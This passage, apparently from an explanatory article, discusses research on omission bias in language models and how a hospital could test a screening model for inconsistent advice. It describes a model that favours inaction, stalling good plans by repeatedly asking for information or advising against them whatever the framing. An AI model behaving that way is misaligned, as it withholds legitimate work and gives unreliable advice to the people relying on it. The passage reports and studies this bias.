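None of these tests asked a model to judge an operational plan with a forecast, a budget and the option of a pilot. Most of the models in OMIT are small or well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The larger models' lower rates give some reason to expect less omission bias in newer ones, but nobody has tested the newest models with the paired frames.

Requiring yes-or-no answers also rules out the response that might be best for the hospital, such as asking for missing information or recommending a trial of the schedule in one theatre. Lee and colleagues told models not to refuse or hedge. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet declined to answer some dilemmas, the researchers asked again and told them to choose. In practice, a model that favours inaction might keep asking for more information, which would delay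 good plans without ever rejecting one.

OMIT measures inconsistency rather than wrongful refusals because its dilemmas have no agreed right answer. But if one outcome is better, a model that chooses inaction in both frames must be wrong in one of them. The hospital could check its screening model for this inconsistency by giving it each of last year's plans twice, once as a plan that needs consent and once as one that will start unless someone stops it. If the model recommends inaction both times, its advice depends on the default and is little help in judging the plan.

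A model's bias would do little harm if the manager ignored its advice. Maier told PsyPost that his team hadn't studied how people react to the models' advice. The Danish doctors gave too little weight to an AI tool's negative results, so a manager might likewise discount a model's "no". But a manager who fears blame for approving the schedule might welcome that answer, because she could tell an inquiry that the AI system had advised against it.
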